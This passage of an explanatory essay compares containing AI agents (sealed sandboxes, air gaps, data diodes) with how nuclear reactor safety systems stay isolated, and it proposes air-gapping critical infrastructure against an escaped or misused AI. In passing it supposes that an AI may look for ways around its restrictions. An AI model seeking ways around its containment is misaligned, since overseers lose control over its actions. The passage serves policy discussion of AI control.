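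Isolation by default makes some tests less informative, which is why the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately used live access. A model that can't break into a network with the tools in a sealed sandbox might succeed with one it could easily download. Testers who rely only on sealed sandboxes could underestimate what a model can do and approve it for release. They could reduce this problem by stocking the sandbox with a wide range of tools, or by allowing live access only for the few tests that need it and watching those closely.

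Safe defaults also do little to stop people who want to connect an AI system to the outside world. A customer who buys an agent to book her holiday will turn on web access if it is off. A safe default may at least make her choose the connection deliberately, and it can limit the connection to the airline she uses.

### Why nuclear safety systems have stayed isolated

Isolation has lasted in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to separate reactor safety systems from outside communication with either an air gap or a data diode, according to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*. A data diode's hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so engineers outside can read temperatures from the plant, but nobody can send a command back through the diode.

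The nuclear industry also had to learn from its own failures. In 2003, a computer worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a broad cybersecurity rule for nuclear plants in 2009.

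Several incentives help keep reactor safety systems isolated. These systems read sensors inside the plant and shut the reactor down if something goes wrong, so they need almost nothing from outside. A plant also can't operate without a licence, and its competitors have to follow the same rules. Liability is probably less important, since a US law from 1957 limits what operators must pay after an accident. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence for regulation than for lawsuits.

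David Robinson, the safety writer who left OpenAI, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts. In his Atlantic essay, he wrote that the companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although losing control of AI could do much more harm than a single meltdown. OpenAI also models its safety cases on these industries, but it admits that such cases are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings complexity that its designers did not plan.

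The comparison is weakest on the value of connection, because a power company loses little by isolating a shutdown system, whereas an AI company that isolated its agents would lose most of what customers pay for. A shutdown system also does the same job for decades and doesn't look for ways around its restrictions. The diode lets readings out and keeps commands from coming in, while a developer containing an AI mainly has to control what goes out. Reversing the diode wouldn't work, because staff still need the system's logs and results.

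Nuclear practice is easier to apply to the systems that an AI might attack. Erik Vaughan, the cybersecurity entrepreneur whose talk Computertrends describes, proposes taking power grids, water supplies, air traffic control and a few other vital systems off the public internet and leaving everything else connected. He would also ban AI from inside these networks, because an air gap can't protect a network from an AI that the operator runs inside it. This would reduce the harm from an escaped or misused AI without requiring every developer to cooperate, but operators would have to pay for private lines and give up convenient remote access. In July 2026 attackers hit more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota whose controls were online through mobile modems with default passwords. The attackers did not need AI, and the US cybersecurity agency then advised operators to disconnect such systems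 as soon as possible.
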